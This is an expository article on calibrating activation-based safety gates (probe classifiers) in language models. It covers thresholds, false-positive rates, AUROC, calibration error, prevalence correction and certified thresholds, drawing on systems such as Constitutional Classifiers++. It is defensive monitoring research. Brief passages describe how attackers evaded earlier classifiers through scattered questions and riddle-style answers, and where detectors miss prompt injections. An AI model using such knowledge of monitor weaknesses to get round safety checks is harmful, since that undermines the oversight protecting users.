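# Calibration of activation-based safety gates in language models under distribution shift

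## What an activation-based safety gate is and how its errors are counted

An activation-based safety gate is a filter that a developer attaches to a large language model to catch harmful requests, such as requests for help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. It works from the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally for each piece of text, whereas most content filters work from the text itself. A small classifier called a probe turns the activations into one score. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the request, sends it to a stronger check, or records it for later review.

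Developers use such gates because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around that training. Every gate stops some harmless requests and lets some harmful ones through. The balance between these two errors depends on the threshold, which the developer chooses from the scores on a sample of prompts. For a gate, the most important sense of calibration is this choice of threshold. Distribution shift is any difference between the developer's sample and the prompts that people later send.

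### From a request to a decision

The model splits a request into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and every layer produces a vector of several thousand numbers, called activations, for that token. The developer has to choose which layers to use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) joins the vectors from all layers end to end and reports that probes on fewer layers let more attacks through.

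The simplest probe is linear. It consists of a weight vector $w$, with one weight for each number in the activation, and a single number $b$, the bias. For the token at position $j$, with activation $x_j$, the probe computes

$$z_j = w \cdot x_j + b.$$

To find $w$ and $b$, the developer collects prompts labeled harmful or harmless, runs them through the language model, and fits the probe to the activations. The fitting pushes $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ towards 1 for harmful prompts and towards 0 for harmless ones. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its output looks like a probability, but the formula does not guarantee that 90% of the prompts with a score of 0.9 are harmful.

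The probe gives each token in a prompt a value, and a pooling rule combines these values into the single score that the gate uses. Suppose four tokens get the values −2, −1, 3 and 0. Their mean is 0, which the sigmoid turns into a score of 0.50. Their maximum is 3, which gives 0.95. A running average that starts at zero and gives half its weight to the newest token peaks at 1, which gives 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9, the gate would flag this prompt under maximum pooling and pass it under the other two rules. A developer who changes the probe or the pooling rule therefore has to choose the threshold again.

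Some gates also keep scoring while the model writes its answer. In Cunningham and colleagues' system, the probe produces a new score at every token, and a single score that crosses the threshold triggers the action. Without smoothing, one odd token could stop a harmless answer, so they average the scores over 16 consecutive tokens in training and keep a running average in use.

Gates differ widely in what they do when a score crosses a threshold. Kramár and colleagues describe a gate with two thresholds, which passes prompts below the lower one, blocks prompts above the upper one, and refers those in between to a language model. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a model that Anthropic released only to vetted partners, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber misuse but block nothing. The partners were mostly defenders who needed the model for work that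 resembles an attack. The harm from a false alarm depends on the gate's action, since a wrongly blocked user loses an answer and a wrongly logged user may never notice.

### Why developers use probes

The gate uses activations that the language model already computes to produce an answer, so it adds only the probe's own arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the amount for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer. A linear probe on all layers performs one multiplication and one addition for each number, about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on a small language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues note that monitoring with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost of serving a request.

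Probes use little compute and can still classify prompts about as well as much larger models. In *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with only 5,377 parameters did better than several far larger language models at classifying prompts from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless requests. The comparison favored the probe, since nobody had tuned the larger models for this kind of data. Cunningham and colleagues ran a fairer test, comparing a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with text classifiers that Anthropic had trained for the same task. On about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to attack the system, the probe beat the smaller text classifier and almost matched the larger one, a tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The text classifiers' scores also agreed more with each other than with the probe's. Detectors that fail on different prompts are worth combining, and Anthropic's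 deployed design combines a probe with a text classifier.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tests a gate on 10,000 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, and tries two thresholds. The counts here are invented.

| Prompts | Total | Flagged at threshold 0.9 | Flagged at threshold 0.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| Harmful | 200 | 160 | 190 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the gate flags. At the threshold of 0.9 it is 100 out of 10,000, or 1%. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags: 160 out of 200, or 80%. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful prompts that the gate passes, here 20%, and always equals one minus the detection rate. The FPR involves only the harmless row and the detection rate only the harmful row, so adding another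 10,000 harmless prompts of the same kind would leave the detection rate untouched. (Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, mixes the rows and so depends on how common harmful prompts are.)

A gate's operating point is its FPR and detection rate at the threshold in use. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 raises the FPR from 1% to 5% and the detection rate from 80% to 95%, so the gate catches 30 more harmful prompts but also stops 400 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm in question. In its account of the cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model for general release, Anthropic says it widened the "safety margin" around harmful requests, accepting more blocked benign prompts in return for fewer misses. It does not say that these classifiers use activations, but any detector with a threshold involves the same trade.

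Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for a probe that guesses and 1 for a probe that ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The example has 10,000 × 200 = 2,000,000 pairs to compare. The two thresholds divide the scores into three bands, and in 1,869,000 pairs the harmful prompt falls in a higher band than the harmless one. In another 123,000 pairs both prompts fall in the same band, so their order can't be determined from the table. The AUROC therefore lies between 0.9345 and 0.996.

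AUROC is useful for comparing probes, but it cannot replace an operating point. If every score rose by the same amount, all two million comparisons would have the same results, so the AUROC would not change. But the gate, with its threshold unchanged, would flag more prompts of both kinds.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a real example of the gap. Its probes, trained on four language models, reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, a set in which alarming words occur in both harmless and harmful prompts. At their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts in part of OR-Bench, a second set whose prompts sound dangerous but are not. AUROC was also lower there, at 0.67 to 0.84, so the ranking had become worse. But a developer could not have predicted from even the best of these AUROC figures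 that the gate would block more than a quarter of such requests.

### A deployed design: Constitutional Classifiers++

These quantities appear in Constitutional Classifiers++, a working system that Anthropic described in January 2026. Its predecessor used two separate text classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. Attackers got past them by scattering a harmful question across harmless-looking code, or by having the model answer in riddles and code words that made no sense without the question. The newer system therefore judges the input and output together, in two stages.

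A linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model under protection, screens all traffic. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted sum of the two classifiers' raw values, before the sigmoid:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The system refuses the exchange only if this combined score is too high. Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and that the system as a whole refused 0.05% of queries. If both percentages are measured in the same units, about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges go to the second stage and about 50 are refused.

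The first threshold can be loose because a false alarm there uses some extra computing but doesn't deny any user an answer. A miss is more serious because a harmful exchange that the probe fails to escalate never reaches the text classifier. The whole system's false-negative rate therefore can't be lower than the probe's at the first threshold.

The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, in which the system scored real traffic without acting on its decisions. (A caption in the appendix instead says the refusal rates come from the first week after deployment.) Cunningham and colleagues do not give the number of queries, so a reader cannot work out how precise the percentage is. They also do not report sorting the queries into harmless and harmful ones. They define the figure as the share of all queries that the system refused, which makes it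 a flag rate. Anthropic's summary for a general audience, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the same 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate.

In practice, the refusal rate and the false-positive rate are probably close. Refused harmless queries are a subset of all refused queries, so if harmful queries make up a tiny part of ordinary traffic, 0.05% is an approximate ceiling on the false-positive rate for that month's traffic. The comparison with the older system is less reliable. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% it published for the original classifiers in 2025. But in the newer paper's own comparison, Anthropic's later implementation of the older design refused only 0.073% of production queries, which would make the drop about a third.

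The refusal rate on ordinary traffic does not measure misses. To look for misses, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack the system, over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts. The attackers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a single attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. This is good evidence that the system is hard to break, but it is not a false-negative rate (FNR), because it counts successful strategies per attempt rather than the share of harmful exchanges that got through. The closest figure to an FNR for a probe comes from their test of the Sonnet 4 probe on the stored attacks, about 1.4% of which succeeded.

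Google DeepMind has also deployed probes, and Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Gemini.

A threshold chosen on one dataset can produce a different refusal rate on another, as the earlier systems in the Constitutional Classifiers++ paper show. Cunningham and colleagues set two text-based systems, the older two-classifier design and a single classifier of whole exchanges, to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. On Anthropic's production traffic, the first refused 0.073%, about a quarter below the target, and the second refused 0.038%, more than half below it. Probes have the same difficulty. When the researchers set a probe and the text classifiers to the same 0.1% on WildChat, the probe flagged more of the harmless scientific requests. A developer who sets a threshold on one sample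 and uses it on another needs to know how much each error rate can change, and in which direction.

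## Two meanings of calibration: accurate probabilities and a kept false-positive rate

A gate's threshold is calibrated if its false-positive rate in use matches the rate the developer chose. For example, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts should still flag 1% of them in use. In statistics, "calibrated" more often describes probabilities. A score is calibrated in this sense if, for example, 90% of all prompts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. A gate can have either property without the other, and the usual measures of calibration test only whether the probabilities are accurate.

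### Scores as probabilities

Let $s$ be a prompt's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $y$ be 1 if the prompt is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $s$ that occurs,

$$P(y = 1 \mid s) = s.$$

The most common measure of how far a probe departs from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the developer sorts $N$ labeled prompts into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $b$, the developer compares the average score $\bar{s}_b$ with the share of prompts that are harmful, $\bar{y}_b$. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of prompts $n_b$ in each bin:

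$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar{s}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|.$$

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2.$$

Suppose a probe gives 50 prompts a score of 0.2, and 10 of them are harmful. It gives another 50 prompts a score of 0.9, and 40 of them are harmful. The score matches the harmful fraction in the first group and differs from it by 0.1 in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. The Brier score is 0.165. Replace the probe with one that gives every prompt a score of 0.5. Half of the 100 prompts are harmful, so the ECE falls to zero, although the new probe does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The Brier score rises to 0.25, correctly indicating that the new probe is worse.

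Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, also point out that a medical forecast giving every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions. They note that ECE is not a proper scoring rule. Proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, reward a forecaster for reporting the true probabilities.

ECE is also unreliable on small test sets. *NEXUS* (2026), which describes a safety system for tool-using language-model agents, reports that the ECE of its risk scores fell from 0.085 to 0.013 after recalibration. The test set had 128 examples and the plot of the results had 15 bins, so an average bin held eight or nine examples. Relabeling one example in a bin of that size changes the bin's harmful share by more than ten percentage points.

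### Turning a score into a probability

A probe can rank prompts fairly well and still give poor probabilities. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto trained linear probes on the activations of four open models to separate correct medical statements from incorrect ones (*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, 2026). The AUROC averaged 0.775 on statements in the style of the training data. The expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.341 across 16 combinations of model and writing style.

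The standard remedy is to fit a map from score to probability on labeled prompts that the probe has not seen. Platt scaling takes the probe's raw value $z$, before the sigmoid, and fits a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$ by logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(az + b).$$

Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature $T$:

$$p = \sigma(z/T).$$

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) made temperature scaling a standard method for correcting a neural network's probabilities. It reports that these probabilities had become less accurate even as classification errors fell, and that temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, was often the most effective correction.

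Temperature scaling with $T = 2$ changes a score of 0.9 to 0.75 and a score of 0.1 to 0.25. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at every temperature. Temperature scaling can therefore correct scores that are too extreme, but not a probe whose scores are all too high. Platt scaling can correct such a probe because its intercept shifts every score in the same direction.

In the medical study, Platt scaling reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a smooth curve, reduced it only to 0.234, and Mishra and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small calibration set. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations stayed above 0.05, a conventional limit for good calibration. But each test used only about 100 statements and ten bins. If a bin holds ten statements and half are correct on average, even perfect probabilities would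 show a gap of about 0.12 by chance, so sampling noise could account for much of the remaining error.

If the slope is positive, both methods keep the prompts in the same order, so a gate flags the same prompts as long as the developer also converts the threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted Platt maps to 22 model-task pairs. The slope was positive every time, so each threshold selected the same answers before and after the mapping.

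In the example with $T = 2$, a threshold of 0.9 becomes 0.75. If the developer forgets to convert it, the gate flags only prompts whose original score was at least 0.988, so it misses more of the harmful prompts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that temperature scaling leaves a classifier's accuracy unchanged. This holds for a harmful-or-harmless classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 because 0.5 is the one score that temperature scaling does not change.

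### Keeping a false-positive rate

Threshold calibration concerns harmless prompts only. For a target FPR of $\alpha$, the developer needs a threshold $t$ such that

$$P(s \ge t \mid y = 0) = \alpha.$$

The developer has to estimate the threshold $t$ from a finite sample of harmless prompts, so the actual false-positive rate will differ somewhat from the target even if the distribution doesn't shift.

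If the scores are calibrated probabilities, a threshold of 0.9 means that at most 10% of the *flagged* prompts are harmless. The FPR is the share of *harmless* prompts that the gate flags, and it could be far below or far above 10%, depending on how many harmless prompts score below the threshold.

The hypothetical gate from the previous section kept its FPR even though its probabilities were wrong. At the threshold of 0.9, its FPR was exactly 1%, but only 160 of the 260 prompts it flagged (62%) were harmful. If its scores were calibrated, at least 90% of the flagged prompts would be harmful.

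The reverse can also happen. Suppose another probe gives only two scores, 0.01 and 0.5, and the developer sets the threshold at 0.4 for a target FPR of 1%. In the second month, many more ambiguous prompts arrive.

| | Harmless, score 0.01 | Harmful, score 0.01 | Harmless, score 0.5 | Harmful, score 0.5 | FPR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First month | 9,900 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1% |
| Second month | 9,900 | 100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 10% |

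In both months, 1% of the prompts that score 0.01 are harmful, and so are half of those that score 0.5, so the probabilities are exactly right and the ECE is zero. But the FPR is ten times its target in the second month, because a larger share of the harmless prompts score 0.5.

### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all prompts that are harmful. Developers often fit probes on data that is about half harmful, since they need enough examples of each kind. In ordinary traffic, harmful prompts may be one in thousands. This difference in prevalence alone changes the probability that a prompt with a given probe score is harmful, without changing the FPR or the detection rate.

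Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a prompt is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless. For a prompt with score $s$ and a prevalence of $\pi$,

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid s)}{P(y=0 \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid y=1)}{P(s \mid y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first factor on the right, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often harmful prompts get this score than harmless ones do. It does not involve prevalence. Write the equation once for the calibration data, with prevalence $\pi_0$ and probability $p_0$, and once for the traffic in use, with prevalence $\pi$ and probability $p$. Dividing one by the other removes the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms, with $\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, leaves

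$$\text{logit}(p) = \text{logit}(p_0) + \text{logit}(\pi) - \text{logit}(\pi_0).$$

Suppose a probe calibrated on data in which half the prompts are harmful gives a prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful, but only one prompt in 10,000 is harmful in deployment. The three terms are 2.197, −9.210 and 0, which add up to −7.013. The corrected probability that the prompt is harmful is about 0.0009, or 0.09%.

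*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives the same correction for classifiers in general. It works only if the distribution of scores stays the same within each class, harmful and harmless. This condition can easily fail. If the developer made training harder by choosing harmless prompts that sound dangerous, ordinary harmless traffic will score lower than those prompts did, and the corrected probabilities will be wrong. The developer also needs to know the new prevalence of harmful prompts, which is hard to estimate when they are rare.

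Researchers in speaker verification, who test whether two recordings come from the same person, often avoid assuming a prevalence. As *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains, they train their systems to output likelihood ratios and let the user supply the prevalence.

The correction adds the same number to every prompt's log-odds, so it has no effect on a gate's decisions if the threshold moves with it. It does matter for how people interpret an alarm. Precision, the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, is

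$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}.$$

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a million prompts include 1,000 harmful ones, and a gate with a detection rate of 80% flags 800 of them. At an FPR of 1%, the gate also flags 9,990 harmless prompts, so its precision is about 7%. At an FPR of 0.05%, it flags about 500 harmless prompts, so its precision is about 62%.

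The invented gate reached 62% precision with an FPR of 1% only because about 2% of its test prompts were harmful. If harmful prompts become 20 times rarer, the FPR must also fall about 20-fold to keep the same precision. A test set's precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of its prompts were harmful.

### When a low calibration error hides missed attacks

Rare attacks also have little influence on the ECE. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) demonstrates this problem on detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in a document or web page that a language model will read. It tests three released classifiers, ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, as well as the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted to judge whether a text contains an injection. The arithmetic of calibration also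 applies to activation gates, but the error rates do not carry over, because all four detectors classify text rather than another model's activations.

On 60 documents with injected scams or misinformation and 778 harmless documents, the larger Prompt-Guard-2 had a pooled ECE of 0.062, which Biswas says would pass a standard audit. On the 60 attacks alone, its calibration error was 0.907. Attacks make up only 7% of the documents, so a detector that gave every document a score of zero would have a pooled ECE of only 0.072. More generally, if a detector gives almost no probability to $m$ attacks among $N$ inputs, those attacks can add at most $m/N$ to the pooled ECE.

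The error of 0.907 on attacks alone means that the detector gave attacks an average score of only 0.093. Every attack has the outcome 1, so this error is the average of $1 - s$, where $s$ is the detector's score. It isn't a calibration error in the usual sense, because a detector that gave all 838 documents their true average risk of 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated and still have an error of 0.928 on attacks alone. The low average score is serious if another system treats the score as a probability of attack.

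For a gate with a suitable threshold, such low scores need not be a problem. Biswas set each detector's threshold for an FPR of 1% on 399 harmless prompts from a different dataset, which put the threshold for the larger Prompt-Guard-2 at 0.004. Most attacks scored above even that, and the detector caught 78% of them. But it also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. None of the detectors kept its FPR across all the datasets:

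| Detector, target FPR 1% | Harmless documents | Harmless prompts from a jailbreak dataset | Harmless prompts with trigger words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 1.3% | 46.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (86M) | 14.5% | 16.6% | 19.2% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 (22M) | 2.7% | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 0.1% | 8.8% | 2.9% |

The detectors did worst on 150 injections that change what the model does without adding harmful content, for instance by telling it to answer in code. The Qwen judge usually scored these above harmless documents, with an AUROC of 0.909, but missed 80% of them. Its threshold was too strict for these documents, giving an FPR of only 0.1%, so a lower one would have caught more. A new threshold couldn't help the three classifiers much, because they gave attacks and harmless documents nearly the same scores, with AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.63. When Biswas reset their thresholds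 to give an FPR of 1% on the harmless documents, the classifiers still missed at least 96% of the attacks.

The study's main measure, severity, is the average of $1 - s$ over the attacks that a detector misses. It was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to compute it. This result is weaker than it sounds, as Biswas partly acknowledges, because a missed attack scores below the threshold by definition. A threshold of 0.004 therefore forces severity above 0.996. Still, the average scores of missed attacks, roughly 0.001 to 0.007, show that many were well below the threshold.

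*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports the share of inputs that a text-based guard model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, had a high rate of these errors as well as a high ECE. A developer testing an activation gate could count such errors separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Because most prompts are harmless, a combined rate could be low even if the gate confidently missed many of the harmful ones.

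### Which calibration a gate needs

A developer who blocks every prompt scoring above a fixed threshold needs threshold calibration. The rule must block the intended share of harmless prompts and enough of the harmful ones, but whether a blocked prompt scored 0.6 or 0.99 doesn't matter.

Probabilities can still help a developer set the threshold. If missing a harmful prompt is $R$ times as bad as blocking a harmless one, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds $1/(1+R)$. For $R = 1{,}000$ that is about 0.1%, so the prompt with a corrected probability of 0.09% would narrowly pass. Flores and colleagues point out that the scores need to be accurate only around this cut-off, since a score of 0.6 that should have been 0.8 doesn't change the decision.

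In a cascade such as Anthropic's two-stage system, the first stage also needs a calibrated threshold, since that threshold determines how many exchanges reach the second stage and caps the whole system's detection rate. Rescaling a score is harmless only if nothing else depends on its scale, and a weighted sum of scores does. Anthropic's weights are 0.55 for the probe's raw value and 0.45 for the text classifier's. Suppose one exchange has a probe value of 2 and a classifier value of 0, and another has 0 and 2.2. Their weighted sums are 1.10 and 0.99, so the first looks more suspicious. If a developer recalibrates the probe with a temperature of 2, the sums become 0.55 and 0.99, and the second looks more suspicious.

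*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) describes the same effect in systems that choose which language model answers a question. Fitting a separate Platt map for each model can change which one the system chooses.

Accurate probabilities are most useful for a human review queue. Reviewers who start with the highest scores need only a good ranking, but their manager needs to know how many alarms will be real. If 200 alarms each have a calibrated probability of 0.3, about 60 should be real. The probabilities have to include the correction for prevalence, or the estimate could be hundreds of times too high. Calibrated probabilities also let reviewers merge alarms from different probes into one queue.

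Better calibration will not necessarily bring more of the system's mistakes to reviewers, though. If reviewers see only the prompts on which a gate is uncertain, they will never see a harmful prompt that it scored near zero. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing between a model's judgment and a human's on 3,163 test items from safety-related tasks. Rescaling the confidence scores lowered the pooled expected calibration error (ECE), but within individual datasets the ECE stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Across 260 configurations, the best choice rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the model or the human alone, whichever was more accurate.

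## Setting the threshold from a finite sample of harmless prompts

A threshold set on a limited sample can miss its target false-positive rate by a wide margin, even if the harmless prompts in use come from exactly the same distribution as the calibration set. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a target of 1%, the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. When the distributions match, the size of this error follows from simple probability, and a developer can allow for it by choosing a stricter threshold.

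### The empirical-quantile rule

The usual method is to set the threshold at the $r$-th largest score among $m$ harmless prompts, where $r$ is about $\alpha m$ for a target FPR of $\alpha$. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth largest score.

Because the rule needs only harmless prompts, it also suits detectors fitted to safe text alone. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors of this kind, which flag any text whose activations look unusual.

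The calibration prompts have to be separate from the probe's training data. Training lowers the probe's scores on the harmless prompts in that data, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new prompts.

Tied scores can also move the FPR away from its target. Suppose a system rounds its scores to two decimals, and 3 of the 1,000 harmless prompts score 1.00 while 40 score 0.99. The tenth largest score is then 0.99. With that score as the threshold, a gate flags 43 prompts (4.3%) if it includes scores equal to the threshold and 3 (0.3%) if it doesn't. Flagging only scores strictly above the threshold is safer for keeping the FPR within its target, and it makes no difference when scores are continuous.

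### How far the true rate can be from the target

Let $F(s)$ be the share of all harmless prompts, including those the developer never sees, that score at or below $s$. A gate with threshold $t$ has a true FPR of $1 - F(t)$.

For each calibration prompt, let $u_i = 1 - F(s_i)$, the share of harmless prompts that score above it. If scores are continuous, $u_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, a random harmless prompt has a 1% chance of being in the top 1% of harmless prompts. So $m$ independent prompts give $m$ independent uniform values, whatever the distribution of the scores. Higher scores have smaller values of $u$, so if the threshold is the $r$-th largest score, the true FPR is the $r$-th smallest $u_i$.

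For the $r$-th smallest number to lie at $x$, $r-1$ of the numbers must fall below $x$ and $m-r$ above it. Its probability density is therefore proportional to $x^{r-1}(1-x)^{m-r}$, which is the density of a beta distribution:

$$\text{FPR} \sim \text{Beta}(r,\; m-r+1), \qquad \text{with mean } \frac{r}{m+1}.$$

*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) uses the same argument to find how often a prediction interval contains the true value.

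For $m = 1{,}000$ and $r = 10$, the true FPR has a mean of 10/1,001, almost exactly 1%, but its central 95% range runs from about 0.5% to 1.7%. It has a 46% chance of exceeding the 1% target and a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%. Two developers using the same probe and rule could get gates whose FPRs differ by a factor of two or three only because they drew different samples.

For low targets, the relative error depends almost entirely on $r$. The standard deviation of the FPR is roughly its mean divided by $\sqrt{r}$, or about a third of the mean when $r = 10$. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes. Its example has a target error rate of 10%, so $r$ is 100 and the true rate is typically between 8% and 12%. The same relative precision requires about 10,000 harmless prompts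 for a target of 1% and about 200,000 for a target of 0.05%.

### A certified threshold

A developer who wants to be confident of meeting the target has to use a smaller $r$. The true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ exactly when fewer than $r$ of the calibration prompts fall in the top $\alpha$ of all harmless prompts. Each prompt falls there with probability $\alpha$, so the number that do is binomial, and

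$$P(\text{FPR} > \alpha) = \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

The certified rule is to choose the largest $r$ for which this probability is at most $\delta$, usually 5%. Equivalently, the 95% upper bound on the FPR must be at most the target. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) developed the rule for classifiers in general, and *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) applies it to activation probes that monitor language-model agents.

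For a target false positive rate of 1% and 1,000 prompts, the probability of exceeding the target is 6.6% at $r = 6$ and 2.9% at $r = 5$. The certified threshold is therefore the fifth largest score instead of the tenth. The 95% upper bound on its false positive rate is about 0.91%.

The stricter threshold catches fewer harmful prompts. The average FPR falls to 0.5%, half the rate the developer was willing to accept. If harmless and harmful scores follow normal curves of equal width, a gate that catches 80% of harmful prompts at an FPR of 1% catches about 72% at an FPR of 0.5%.

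In a simulation, Tong and colleagues drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, about half from each class. They used the ordinary rule to set a threshold on each data set for an FPR of at most 5%, and only about half of the thresholds met that target. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the FPR over five parts of the data, did no better. With the certified rule, at least 95% of the thresholds met the target.

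The same calculation can bound the false-negative rate if the developer uses harmful prompts in place of harmless ones. But attackers look for prompts that the gate misses, so the attacks a developer has collected are unlikely to be independent draws from the distribution of future attacks.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The strictest threshold that the rule can give is the largest harmless score, at $r = 1$. Its true FPR exceeds $\alpha$ only if none of the $m$ prompts fall in the top $\alpha$, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. This must be at most $\delta$, so

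$$m \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, a target of 5% needs 59 harmless prompts, a target of 1% needs 299, and a target of 0.05% needs 5,990. The minimum is close to three divided by the target. (Tong and colleagues also give 59 for the 5% target, but two further examples in their paper, 45 and 29, are the wrong way round. A 10% target at 95% confidence needs 29.)

If the sample is smaller than this, even a threshold set at the largest observed score can't be certified. The developer can collect more harmless prompts, or accept a higher target FPR or lower confidence. Otherwise the rule sets the threshold to infinity and the gate abstains, meaning it flags nothing. Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibrating a monitor on a web agent, too few for even a 10% target, and reported an abstention instead of an FPR of zero. This is the right way to report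 it, because a gate that can't flag anything also has a detection rate of zero.

Meeting the minimum only makes certification possible. With 300 prompts and a target of 1%, the certified threshold has an average FPR of 0.33%, so the gate gives up many of the detections that a 1% FPR would allow. For this target, the two rules compare as follows:

| Harmless prompts | Rank under the quantile rule | Central 95% range of its FPR | Certified rank | Average FPR at the certified rank |
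|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% | none | – |
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.4% | 1 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 5 | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 84 | 0.84% |

### What other methods guarantee

Split conformal prediction is a widely used method for turning any score into a decision with a known error rate. For a gate, it sets the threshold at the score of rank $r = \lfloor (m+1)\alpha \rfloor$, which is again the tenth largest of 1,000 scores for a target of 1%. A new harmless prompt is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in a ranking with the calibration prompts, so it scores above the threshold with probability $r/(m+1)$, which is at most $\alpha$. This assumes only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration prompts and the new prompt is equally likely.

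The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) works through an example with 30 calibration points and a target error rate of 10%. The guarantee holds, yet the true error rate has a 15% chance of exceeding 15% and a 4% chance of exceeding 20%. A developer normally calibrates once and keeps the threshold, so a bad draw affects every later prompt.

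The certified rule limits the chance that an unlucky sample sets the threshold too low, but it assumes that the calibration prompts are independent. If a set of 1,000 prompts consists of 100 different prompts, each copied ten times, the ten largest scores are identical, so the tenth largest and the fifth largest give the same threshold. The average FPR at that threshold is still 0.99%, but the 95% range is 0.03% to 3.6%, and the chance of exceeding 1% is 37%. Real calibration sets have milder forms of this duplication, such as many prompts from one user or one template. The developer should count these as fewer independent prompts.

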